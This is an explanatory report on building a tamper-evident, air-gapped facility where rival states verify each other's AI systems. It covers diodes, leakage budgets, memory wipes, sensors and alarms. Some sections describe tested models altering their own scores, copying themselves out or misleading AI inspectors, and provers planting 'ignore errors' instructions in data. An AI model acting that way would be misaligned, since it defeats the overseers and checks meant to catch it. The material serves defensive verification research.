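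Alarms are harder to send safely because they must go out immediately, so their timing can carry information. A cluster that set off an alarm at a chosen second of the day would send about 16 bits, since a day has 86,400 seconds and log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16.4. But every alarm would bring investigators into the room, so a spy could not use this method often.

### How a data diode works

The parties can bring data in through a *data diode*, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built from about $70 of parts. Two converters turn electrical signals into light and back, and a fiber runs from the first converter's transmitting port to the second one's receiving port. Electrical tape covers the second converter's transmitting port, so it cannot send anything back.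 A splitter returns some of the light to the first converter, which otherwise would not start sending.

A firewall can also restrict the direction of traffic, but it relies on software, and a hacker who finds a flaw in that software can change the rules. Military and intelligence agencies use diodes to pass data into classified networks, and nuclear power plants use them too. Some commercial models cost more than $100,000.

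Electrical tape would not satisfy a rival state. Cankaya wants the receiving device to have no laser and the sending device to have no light detector. The prover could also put fiber splitters on both sides of the diode and watch for light traveling the wrong way. The parts are cheap enough that each side could take apart dozens of copies.

The main practical drawback is that the receiver cannot request lost data again. Story and den Besten sent one billion bits through their diode 10,000 times with each of several programs and settings. Netcat, a simple program, failed about 6 percent of the time. Nearly all the losses they traced with their own test program occurred because the receiving computer read incoming data too slowly. The fastest setup that never failed added 50 percent extra data for error correction and took 1.61 seconds per transfer.

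At that speed, a terabyte model would take about 3.6 hours to enter the facility. The 36 petabytes of checkpoints needed to check 3,000 training steps would take almost 15 years, so they would have to arrive on hard drives or through much faster diodes.

Reliability matters more here than in most uses, because a prover that cannot produce a record fails the check. A terabyte takes 8,000 of these transfers, and even 10,000 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 0.03 percent, which would mean two or three losses per terabyte. The receiving computer can detect a loss by hashing what arrived, but it cannot send a message back, so the sender should transmit everything at least twice.

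### Why a one-way link still lets attacks in

A diode that points inward stops secrets from leaving through it, even if an attacker controls every computer inside. It does not stop hostile data from entering, and the facility still needs another way to send out its verdicts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists an attack in which malicious software enters a protected network and sends data out along the return path.

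GCSB's *Diodes*, a section of New Zealand's government security manual, recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change may indicate an attack. It also notes that separate paths in and out make it much harder to attack a system and extract data by the same route. This protection is weaker in a neutral facility, because the verifier already has a cluster inside and can send it instructions without having to break in.

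The challenges could carry those instructions. If the verifier freely picks records from a list of one billion, each pick conveys about 30 bits, so 3,200 picks convey 96,000 bits, enough for a small program. Choosing the records with a joint random number would prevent this, but the verifier could then no longer pick records that looked suspicious. The parties might therefore allow a few free picks per day.

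The prover would have to break in through a hostile file. A small trusted device in each cluster could hash every record before any complicated software opened it, and reject any record that did not match an earlier commitment. The prover would then have to plant the file in its traffic weeks in advance, without knowing which records the verifier would check. It could still probably get the file into the verifier's sample by planting many copies. If one record in a thousand contained the file, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one copy 96 percent of the time. But among a billion records, the prover would have committed to a million copies of the attack, which it could not remove later.

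For an AI company with a single owner, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it. People then review at least some of the data the software flags. Human review would be harder for two rivals, because a reviewer from the verifier's side would see the prover's secrets, and a reviewer from the prover's side might approve the prover's own attack. The parties could use a neutral reviewer who agreed to stay under guard for some time afterward, but few experts would want the job.

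### Three grades of air gap

People use "air gap" for very different arrangements. In the strictest, staff carry everything in and out on physical media. A looser version brings data in through diodes, but staff still carry the verdicts out. The loosest also sends verdicts out over a narrow link that both sides check, as in Cankaya's design.

The table assumes the two sides open the door together once a day. It counts only the time spent waiting at the wall, not the time the check takes.

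| Grade | Longest wait for one question | Longest wait for ten questions in a row | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried media only | 2 days | 20 days | Corrupt staff and altered storage devices |
| Diodes in, carried verdicts out | 1 day | 10 days | Hostile data can enter at any time |
| Diodes in, checked link out | Minutes | Hours | A permanent path out of the room |

If all data crosses the air gap on carried media, attackers can send something only when the door opens, and both sides can examine each item. But a hard drive contains its own small computer, which someone may have altered, and it can hold far more than its label suggests. The parties could ban drives that have been inside from leaving. Verdicts should leave on something with little room for hidden data, such as a daily report that a clerk from each side copies from a screen onto paper. A single 64-character hash could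 identify the whole list of records that passed.

Another option is to send data in through data diodes, which are one-way links, and have clerks carry the verdicts out by hand. The prover can then deliver ordinary records within minutes, and the clerks still control everything that leaves. An attacker who sends in a hostile file has to wait up to a day for any sign that it worked, which makes it hard to adjust an attack by trial and error. But the verifier's cluster could receive instructions at any hour, so both sides would need to monitor the link constantly.

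If the room is in a third country, the data may also have to travel over a long cable. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between sites, but still list as an open question whether anyone can secure such a connection against a hostile state. Couriers could carry the most sensitive files instead.

**Diodes in, checked link out.** This option is the fastest and the best for a long investigation. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed would strip hidden signals from the messages. The outgoing link can be extremely slow, because a thousand verdicts per day, each with a 256-bit hash, require only about 3 bits per second. If hardware enforced that limit, leaking even a trillion-parameter model compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter would take about 1,000 years. But a 256-bit key could still leak in less than a minute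 and a half, so the clusters would have to compare every message before it left.

For routine checks, the middle option seems the best compromise. The verifier often asks about events weeks or months old, so another day's delay hardly matters. Carried media might suit military models, where the prover has the most to lose. The outgoing link is worth its extra risk mainly when a check must prevent something, such as the release of a dangerous model.

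### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes the closest design for a single owner. Its purpose-built facilities would run finished AI models at Security Level 5, to keep the models, algorithms and user data secret and prevent anyone from altering them.

The design divides the system into strict partitions, so an attacker who controls one can't automatically reach the others. Data diodes allow data to move in only one direction. Partitions that have to exchange messages use formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved to have certain security properties. RAND wants engineers to apply this discipline from the first concept down to the circuits, leave out every unnecessary feature, and use formal methods for the most critical components.

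Such a data center would be secure but inconvenient, with limited outside connections, fixed software and few people able to get near the machines. RAND therefore recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. It says builders could use proven technology today, and calls for detailed designs and prototypes as the next step.

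Parts of this approach could work well for two rivals. Each state can check a mathematical proof with its own software, so it doesn't have to trust the person who wrote the proof. Cankaya would have a state trust only software that can be formally verified or that the state made at home. But a proof covers only the design, so a factory could still build something different. A proof also cannot show that the parties chose the right properties to prove. For example, a gate might correctly release only messages that match, even if those messages reveal too much.

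A verification facility can restrict its output to short verdicts, which leave less room for hidden data than the long answers RAND's inference data center has to send its users.

An owner can keep strangers away from the machines and leave the software unchanged for years. These operating limits are harder to apply to a shared verification facility, because rivals will insist on inspecting the machines and the facility will need new tests as models change.

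The owner of an ordinary data center can install a security fix the same day it discovers a flaw. In a neutral facility, if one state proposed a fix, the other would want to examine it first, and would learn about the flaw by doing so. If the first state's military or banks ran the same software, its rival could attack them before they had installed the fix. A state might therefore keep quiet about a flaw that endangered the facility. Software written only for the facility would reduce this conflict, but it would have had less testing in ordinary use.

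### Programs both sides can read and questions one side cannot

The prover needs to know that a test program will not steal its model, and the verifier needs to keep the test questions secret. Separating the program from the questions can meet much of both needs.

Each side would read the program's source code, build the program from it on its own computers, and hash the result. If the hashes matched, both sides would add the signatures that the clusters require before running the program. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues similarly allows only tested and signed software on the machines that hold a company's most valuable models, and it bars anyone from writing code on them interactively.

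The secret questions would enter separately, as plain text. The program would pass each question to the model, compare the reply with the verifier's answer key and release only a result in the agreed form. The prover would have to commit to the model before the questions arrived, so it could not retrain the model to pass.

The prover would still worry that some questions were really espionage. Letting it approve each question beforehand would reveal the test. Instead, the verifier could commit to all its questions in advance, and the two sides could draw lots after the test to decide which ones it had to disclose. If 5 of 100 questions were improper, disclosing 20 at random would expose at least one of the 5 about 68 percent of the time. The verifier would have to replace the 20 disclosed questions before the next test. It could not disclose questions that contained dangerous knowledge, so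 neutral experts would have to review those in secret.

### AI inspectors

A simple program can check whether two hashes match, but it cannot reliably judge whether a long conversation is about designing a weapon. For that, the facility would probably need an AI inspector, a model that reads the prover's data and gives a verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested this idea with an AI auditor that read a private codebase and answered the verifier's questions with only "true," "false," "unsure" or "error." A separate filter blocked any other output, in case a manipulative question made the auditor reveal more.

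For 21 computer science papers, Rowstron used the system to check whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system answered "no" to both questions in all 21 cases. With the right papers, five answers were unexpected, but they seemed correct when a person looked at the code.

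Answers to more subjective questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, were less stable. Eighteen of 63 answers changed between the two rounds, even though the code was the same. Rowstron interpreted most of these as borderline cases.

This instability would be a problem in a room where three clusters have to agree on a verdict. If each cluster used a different AI inspector, they would often disagree on borderline cases and reach no verdict. If all three used the same inspector and reproduced its calculations exactly, they would agree but make the same mistakes. The parties could use one inspector for the daily verdicts and have different ones recheck old records later. The inspectors would also have to run inside the facility, unlike Rowstron's auditor, which sent the code it read to an outside company's model over the internet.

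The prover can try to mislead an inspector by planting text in the data, such as an instruction to ignore errors. Rowstron does not think the system can keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. The system fixes the hash of every file before the audit and keeps a signed log of what the auditor read, so a successful trick leaves evidence. This may deter a company that could end up in court, but a state would have less to fear, especially because only the prover can decrypt the log of the auditor's reasoning. In a neutral facility, the log should stay inside, where a later inspector could examine it.

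Thiergart and colleagues say that reliably detecting such content is an open research problem and that the best current defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The parties can make the attack harder by giving inspectors less text to read. Cankaya mentions an inspector by Hausenloy and Li that uses measurements such as power draw, memory use and temperature to tell training from ordinary use. A prover could falsify those numbers, but it would have trouble hiding a written instruction in them. Such measurements don't help an inspector judge what a conversation is about.

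### When the model itself attacks

The facility also has to contain the models it tests. A model could try to alter its own score or pass information to another machine, even if the prover had not told it to. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defenses to later versions of their draft.

The air gap keeps such a model off the internet, but the model would still be close to the computers that decide its verdict. The safest arrangement would run it on chips connected only to the small trusted device that supplies the questions and collects the replies. The model would get no tools and no access to the program that calculates the score. These rules would prevent some tests, such as testing whether a model can attack a network. For those tests, the parties could build a small dummy network inside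 the room and erase it afterward.

The replies are still a risk. If an AI inspector grades them, the model can write text meant to mislead the inspector, just as a prover can plant such text in a file.

### How much a verdict reveals

Even a truthful verdict reveals some information. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, so 1,000 freely chosen questions can extract up to 1,000 bits. In Rowstron's example, a verifier asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks about the second bit, and so on. Truthful answers to 256 such questions would reveal a 256-bit key.

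Rowstron's defense limits the number of questions per session. With four possible answers, each reply conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 replies convey at most 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit key, but four sessions could in theory reveal all of it, so the facility would need a limit that covered months or years.

Routine verdicts reveal much less, because the verifier can usually predict them. If a fraction *p* of randomly chosen records fails, the average information in each verdict is

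H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If one verdict in 1,000 is a failure, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, or 11 bits for 1,000 verdicts. Choosing the records jointly and at random therefore matters here too, because it stops the verifier from using a routine check to ask a series of questions of its own choosing.

When a verifier tests a model's abilities, the form of the reported result greatly affects how much information it can reveal. Suppose the verifier asks 1,000 secret questions. A list of which ones the model got right could reveal 1,000 bits. The total score has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most 10 bits. A statement that the score was above or below an agreed limit reveals at most one bit.

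The same reasoning applies to an investigation where each question depends on the last answer. In one of Rowstron's tests, the verifier's AI agent needed 5 to 10 rounds for complicated questions. If that agent ran inside the facility, on the verifier's cluster, only its final conclusion would have to leave. This would reduce the leakage from as much as 20 bits to one bit and avoid the long waits at the air gap.

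The parties could combine these amounts in a *leakage budget*, the number of bits about the prover's secrets that they are willing to let escape. Cankaya leaves open what budget, if any, would be acceptable. If they chose 200 bits per year, deliberately failed audits could leak about 53 bits under the strictest cap considered earlier, and physical leakage might use another 50. The remaining 97 bits would be enough for nine test scores or 97 pass-or-fail results.

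Such a budget is useful for comparing designs, but it counts all bits equally. One bit that reveals whether a military model can recognize a certain submarine may do more harm than 50 random bits of its weights. So the parties would have to limit the subjects of the questions as well as their number.

A budget can cover only a fixed, simple output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in complex files, and that filters can reduce the leakage but are unlikely to eliminate it. The facility should therefore never release written explanations, charts or samples of the prover's data, even if they might help in a dispute.

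### If the cryptography weakens

Nearly everything that crosses the gap depends on cryptography. Encryption protects the prover's files on the way in, signatures show which programs both sides approved, and hashes tie the prover to its records. The parties should not assume that today's methods will stay secure for as long as the agreement lasts. Two once widely used hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, have already failed. Researchers produced two different inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and did the same for SHA-1 in 2017.

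A spy could copy an encrypted file today and decrypt it years later if the encryption method is broken. This is a good reason to send as little secret data as possible over long cables, and it favors a room on the prover's premises.

If the signature method were broken, an attacker could approve a malicious program in the other side's name. The parties could then sign everything again with a new method. Each side should also keep its own list of approved programs, so that a forged signature alone would not be enough to get a program approved.

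A broken hash function would be worse for the verifier. If the prover could construct two files with the same hash, it could commit to one and later show the other. The network taps could guard against this by using two hash functions of different design from the start, since the prover would then need two files whose hashes matched under both functions.

If one hash function began to look weak, the parties would have to rehash the stored records with a replacement while they still trusted the old commitments. If a data center stored 1,260 petabytes per year, one device hashing 100 billion bits per second would need more than three years to process a year's records, while a hundred such devices would need about 12 days. The verifier would also have to confirm that the old and new hashes covered the same data, so equipment it trusted would have to process the prover's entire archive.

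The taps would need new hash functions too. A tap with fixed logic and no software is hard to hack but, for the same reason, hard to update. Teams from both sides might have to replace the hashing circuit in every tap and repeat the random inspections. The parties could prepare for this by putting the circuit on a removable module and keeping tested spares with a different hash function in a jointly guarded store.

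## How could the facility keep showing that nobody has tampered with it?

An attacker may need only one unwatched hour to fit a memory interposer or run a fiber through a wall, so a room that passed every test may no longer be safe months later. The parties would need *continuous integrity verification*, ongoing checks that the facility remains as both of them approved it.

These checks cover three things: the enclosure (the walls, the door, and the openings for power and cooling), the hardware (the computers, cables and sensors), and the software state (everything the computers hold in memory at a given moment). Guards can watch the door and an X-ray can reveal an extra circuit board, but nobody can see what a computer holds in memory, so the parties have to check the software state another way.

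### Watching the room and its machines

Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts cameras and seals on stores of nuclear material so that its inspectors do not have to stay there. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a factory in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with good preparation, AI verification could be about as difficult as the problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. It also recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. The comparison is less encouraging at the gate, because missiles are much harder to smuggle out than items that fit in a pocket.

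Cankaya divides the checks into continuous and occasional ones. Guards and sensors would constantly monitor the perimeter, the cables, suspicious radio signals or sounds, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would occasionally examine a random sample of the optical parts, sensors and seals, and confirm who made each device. Harack and colleagues suggest overlapping sensors, such as ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. These could detect someone opening a rack without revealing what the chips compute.

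Harack and colleagues think that such monitoring, if done correctly, would not affect the prover's security. This seems too optimistic for the checking room, where a microphone or camera could pick up signals from a dishonest computer. The parties could reduce the risk by pointing the cameras at the metal enclosure from outside. Cankaya would let the verifier's sensors send only an alarm.

A seal is a fastening designed to leave a mark if someone opens and recloses it. It reveals tampering only when someone examines it, and a skilled attacker might copy it or get in through an unsealed panel. Chip fingerprints, such as the physically unclonable functions discussed earlier, can expose a swapped chip, but not an interposer beside a genuine one. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable attacker using unknown methods would leave a trace. He therefore treats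 seals and fingerprints as only one layer, and adds cameras, sensors and perhaps guards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop.

Guards from both sides could work in pairs, and the door could have a lock for each side. A state would then have to corrupt one of its rival's guards and defeat the sensors to spend time inside unobserved.

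### Asking a computer what is in its memory

Chips can sign a statement of the software they loaded, but the parties cannot rely on the signature if someone has stolen the signing keys. A *memory challenge*, which is a timed test of what a computer holds in memory, needs no secret key.

To let the prover check that the verifier's cluster is clean before new files enter the room, staff first restart the machines with a minimal program. The prover's testing device sends each machine a random number, which the machine uses to generate enough unpredictable data to fill its memory, overwriting what was there. The device then requests the data at randomly chosen locations and times each response. A machine that has kept a hidden program has no room for some of the data. If the device requests a missing piece, the machine has to recalculate it or fetch it from elsewhere, and either should take longer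 than reading it from memory.

According to Cankaya, a computer can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching data from another machine takes 1,000 to 2,000, even over a very fast network. On a well-tuned connection, nearly all random variation in timing stays within about 80 nanoseconds, so a testing device should be able to measure the difference. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this between two servers. The checking room depends less on precise timing, because staff can unplug the cables between machines before the test.

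*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that work even if the machine can communicate with a helper, as long as the helper is too far away to answer in time. In one version, the machine calculates each piece of data by hashing several earlier pieces. A cheater that discards a piece would have to recalculate many others to restore it.

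Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing this approach on AI hardware. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes how the team first filled more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, as well as an attached disk, then moved to a server with Nvidia H200 chips. They assumed that each answer might take up to a millisecond, in which time the server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. They therefore arranged the data so that restoring a missing piece would take at least 65,536 hashes.

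This makes filling the memory slow, because the machine has to calculate many pieces that it does not keep. The team's first method would have needed 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes). Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel was much faster. The team estimated from its measurements that filling all the working memory in one tray of an Nvidia GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

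Disks take far longer to wipe. The team's one-terabyte disk was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could therefore take more than 24 hours to fill. This is a good reason to build the checking computers without disks and keep the prover's files in a separate storage unit. Without disks, a daily 43-minute wipe would take up only 3 percent of the machines' time.

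*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) uses timing to check that a small computer holds exactly the approved software. The computer restores an approved copy of its memory, then runs a calculation that uses every part of that memory, in random order, 500 times. Malicious code cannot stay in the memory without displacing something the calculation needs, so it has to keep moving in and out, which slows the calculation.

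In the experiment, checking 192 kilobytes took about 9.6 seconds. A single malicious instruction added at least one millisecond, while normal runs typically varied by less than 0.2 milliseconds. The test caught the attack every time, but it also raised false alarms in 0 to 9 percent of honest runs, depending on the statistical method. With only 50 honest runs, even zero false alarms is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6 percent.

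One pass through the board's full 4 gigabytes took 28 minutes. At that speed, a terabyte would take almost five days, so the method is better suited to the small instructors than to the powerful executors they direct. It also depends on the hardware being unaltered.

### Proving that secret data are gone

The same challenge gives the prover evidence that the verifier's cluster has deleted the prover's files after a check. If the cluster can produce random data from everywhere in its memory, it has little room left for the files. The verifier can test the prover's cluster for copies of the verifier's secret questions in the same way.

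All the connected machines have to be full at the same time. Otherwise, as samdorey points out, a cheater could move files from one machine to another before the wipe.

The chance of catching a cheater depends on how much data it wants to keep. If it keeps one gigabyte of a terabyte, each random question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a gap, and 3,000 questions would hit one about 95 percent of the time. But a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, the size of one piece of data in Amodo's test. A terabyte holds about 31 billion such pieces, so 3,000 questions would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the gap. The challenge can show that a cluster has deleted a model, but not that it has deleted a key or a short message.

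Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, compared seven of these methods on small devices. In one example, if the user accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheater passes, 71 questions about 8 kilobytes of memory guarantee the erasure of only 90 percent. They also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which must withstand laboratory attempts to recover the old data.

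The wipe does not cover all memory. The operating system and drivers have to stay in memory while the test runs, and network switches have their own memory. Amodo's team expects to reduce the unwiped part to less than one gibibyte. That is too small for a trillion-parameter model, even compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, but about a dozen such machines could together hold one. Disks also have spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach.

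A state that built its own computer could also have given it more memory than it declared, and the test would fill only the declared memory. Wiping can therefore limit how much secret data builds up in the room, but it would not make it safe to remove parts that can hold data.

### Who monitors the monitors?

Doku and Dinda's method needs a separate device to time the answers, and they assume nobody can tamper with that device or its cable. In a neutral facility, someone would have to check the timer, and if another device did so, someone would have to check that device too. Harack and colleagues see the same problem in any air-gapped facility. If the monitoring equipment is also behind the air gap, both sides need some way to tell that nobody has altered it.

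The parties could end this chain with parts so simple that inspectors can examine them completely. For example, a wire around the enclosure could carry a steady current that stops if someone cuts the wire. Inspectors could replace the wire at random and take the old one to a laboratory. This would work for doors, panels and cables, but no simple part can detect from video whether a technician has just switched two circuit boards.

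For such tasks, each side could install its own camera, timer or radio sensor and rely only on that one, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for the processors in their gateway. The chain then ends at a different device for each side, so the two sides don't need a monitor that both trust. But each side has to accept its rival's sensors. Cankaya and colleagues would let both sides test the sensors, but the prover's main protection is the limit on what the sensors can send.

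If a sensor sends a message only when it detects tampering, an attacker can cut the cable and the guards will assume nothing is wrong. It is safer for the sensor to send a regular "all is well" signal and for the guards to treat its absence as an alarm. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors inside an air-gapped building could signal their judgments with something as simple as flags visible from far outside. A sensor could similarly keep a lamp lit while all is well, but an attacker could replace the lamp with an identical-looking one that never goes out.

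One option might be for the verifier to store a list of secret random codes in its sensor and give the prover a hash of each one. Every hour, the sensor would send out the next code. The prover would hash it to confirm that it was the agreed code and therefore contained no hidden message. The verifier's staff would check it against their own copy of the list. An attacker who had replaced the sensor would not have the list, so they could not send the right code. If the sensor detected tampering, it would erase the list and stop sending codes.

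A compromised sensor could still send information through the time at which it stops sending codes. With one code per hour, it has 24 possible stopping times a day, which can convey about 4.6 bits. An alarm that could go off at any second of the day could convey about 16 bits. With hourly codes, people outside might wait an hour for the warning, but switches inside the room could cut the power immediately. The method also fails if an attacker can read the codes before the sensor erases them. Cankaya still lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems.

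### Was it a fault or an attack?

Frequent checks produce false alarms even if each check is reliable. Suppose the facility checks 200 machines, seals and sensors every hour, or 4,800 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the guards will get a false alarm about every two days, or about 175 a year. If a real attack also sets off one alarm a year, only 1 alarm in 176 will be genuine, and the guards may stop taking alarms seriously.

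To reduce false alarms, the parties could respond only when two different sensors raise an alarm together. If the sensors' errors were independent, a double false alarm would occur about once in 57 years. But if each sensor detected 90 percent of attacks, both would detect only 81 percent. A shared cause, such as a thunderstorm, could also set off both sensors. If one in 100 false alarms had such a cause, there would be almost two double false alarms a year. Repeating a test has the same weakness. Doku and Dinda warn that an overheated processor can slow their test by tens of milliseconds, while the smallest attack adds only one millisecond. A second run in the same hot room would probably give a second false alarm.

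A genuine computing error may have been caused deliberately. A cosmic ray can change a bit in memory, but *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can also use an ordinary program to change bits in a graphics chip's memory. Error-correcting memory can detect the damage and repair or report it, according to AMD's security notice, also titled *GPUHammer*. The reports would show investigators that a memory error had occurred, but not necessarily its cause.

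Patterns over time are more useful. Accidental faults should affect all kinds of work at similar rates. Suppose the facility has 30 unexplained failures in a year, and 15 of them interrupt checks of military models, which use 5 percent of the computing time. By chance, one or two failures would normally fall there, and the probability of 15 or more is less than one in a billion. The pattern could come from tampering or from an unusual fault in the software for military models, but in either case investigators would know to look at those checks.

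Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, so that they learn what false alarms it usually produces. He also wants them to agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more at each stage. He does not specify the stages, but the table gives one possible version.

| Stage | What happens | Who sees secret data? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machines repeat the check automatically | Nobody | 1 hour |
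| 2 | Other machines repeat it, and both sides compare error reports | Nobody | 1 day |
| 3 | A mixed team inspects the seals, cables and hardware with the power off | Nobody | 1 week |
| 4 | Neutral assessors examine the disputed data inside the room | The assessors | 1 month |
| 5 | The two governments decide how to respond | Nobody new | As agreed |

Investigations of most accidents should end by the second stage. The fourth stage is risky because the assessors will remember what they have seen, even if they report only whether they found a violation. Harack and colleagues suggest banning the assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for several years afterward. They consider isolating them for years unworkable in most situations.

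Deadlines would stop a cheater from delaying indefinitely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Harack and colleagues describe a system that encrypts a newly trained model with keys from both sides. The verifier could withhold its key until the two sides had settled the dispute, which would give the prover a strong reason to help. The verifier could also use unfounded complaints to delay the release of a valuable model, so the deadlines should bind both sides.

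Cankaya wants every investigation to determine whether the cause was technical error or malice. This may be impossible when a single bit changes and the change never recurs. The parties could instead set a limit on unexplained alarms, as they would for failed audits, and respond only if the alarms exceed it or form a suspicious pattern. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a crisis over ambiguous technical signs.

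### Repairs without a new opening for attack

Hardware faults also require repairs, which give someone a legitimate reason to open a sealed machine. At the earlier estimate of 96 failures a day among 200,000 AI chips, a room with 39 chips would have about seven failures a year, and a facility with 1,000 chips would have one about every two days.

In the small room, the parties could avoid most repairs by installing extra chips at the start. Twenty spares would last almost three years at that failure rate. When a chip failed, staff could turn it off and assign its work to a spare without opening the rack. Power supplies and pumps would need spares too.

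When someone has to open a rack, Harack and colleagues expect the verifier's inspectors to return. A team from both sides could first wipe the machines that still work and cut the power. Both sides would check the old seal, choose the replacement part at random from a store they guard jointly, and film the work from outside the rack. They would then apply a new seal, repeat the memory challenge and rerun several old checks with known results. The prover's files should not go back on the machine until it has passed these tests.

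If the broken part cannot complete a memory challenge, staff should keep it in the room's locked store until any dispute is over, and only then shred it. Any equipment that investigators use to examine the part would also have to stay in the room.

Replacing a whole generation of chips would be closer to building a new facility. The parties could fit out a second room while the first kept working, and move the checks there only after both sides had approved the new room.

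## How close are these designs to a working facility?

Engineers can already buy many of the parts that a neutral verification data center would need, but nobody has assembled them in one room and paid skilled attackers to break in. Tests of the separate parts are only weak evidence that the whole facility would be secure. For example, a camera and a computer might each pass their own tests, but an attacker could still use the computer's indicator lights to signal to the camera. A room with 20 kinds of equipment has 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) that might interact in ways their makers never considered.

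Amodo Design, the engineering company that tested memory wipes, graded the field's progress in 17 areas of engineering in the Verification SitRep. Only four areas were active, and Amodo graded most of the rest "not started" or "not on track." The 17 areas are the engineering behind AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a slowdown that the United States and China could verify with network taps and reruns. The documentation for *Fides*, an open-source program that addresses some of these areas, lists the grades.

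The areas with low grades are the ones a neutral facility depends on most. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, work was not on track for the security of the computers that do the reruns, for physical security, or for assurance that taps are correctly installed. Red-teaming of the reruns, in which hired experts attack a system to find flaws, had not started. The algorithms for comparing a rerun with the original had advanced much further.

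### Products, prototypes and paper designs

Network taps are among the most mature parts. Cankaya points to the Frankfurt stock exchange, whose operator used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Fiber splitters, data diodes and shielded rooms are also on sale. So are programmable chips from a closely controlled supply chain, used in air-defense communications. These products have a good record, but mostly with a single owner who wants them to work, such as a stock exchange, which has no reason to fool its own taps.

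Taps for the much faster links between AI chips are less certain. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether a split fiber would still carry enough light without an amplifier, and whether factories could make secure taps quickly enough.

Other parts work in a laboratory. Researchers have hashed data at high speed on programmable chips, though Cankaya knows of no product that does it. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the comparison method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, reports experiments with a simpler control that slows the links between groups of chips. Training depends on those links far more than answering questions does, so a strict limit could block training and still let models answer questions. Amodo has built a prototype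 that limits the links of a single tray of chips. If such limits held, the facility would have fewer training runs to check.

A working prototype may be little evidence that a design is secure. In the third of 15 rounds of one demonstration, *Fides* caught a simulated device that hid training steps among ordinary requests. But the program had generated both the honest and the dishonest activity, and according to its documentation, a determined cheater could defeat the part that tells them apart. The documentation also classes six of Amodo's 17 areas as purely physical, so programming will not advance them.

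The neutral facility as a whole is still a paper design. Cankaya and colleagues have only a schematic and a simulation of their gateway, and nobody has built the three-cluster room. Cankaya describes a check starting from a system that is already running and leaves the instructions for setting it up securely to later work, which is a large omission for a room that two rivals have to build together.

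*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, similarly reports that many approaches in the wider field were not ready for use at scale. Participants did think that recent advances were making stronger verification technically feasible. Proving which version of a model is running seemed feasible with current methods, but confidential computing was generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

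### Lucid Computing's testbed

The startup Lucid is trying to arrange the attacks on a whole system that have been missing so far. Over 18 months, it plans to install verification equipment in a working cluster at a government-funded research institute in Europe, which will oversee attempts to break the equipment. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review beforehand. The two are to agree on publication rules before testing starts and to publish the results even if the system fails.

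The first version covers two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. It has to support claims about where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing and which model they have loaded.

An added control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the other parts' built-in software, gives the server an identity and signs readings of its power use. The chips' confidential computing features attest to the model. A programmable network card restricts the server's traffic and commits to measurements of the traffic but not to its contents. A separate computer compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a hash that links it to the one before, so nobody can rewrite an old one unnoticed.

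The attackers plan to target the servers' debugging ports and replace the memory chips that store firmware. They will also try to forge attestations and power readings, route data around the network controls, flood the system, exploit side channels and tamper with the hardware.

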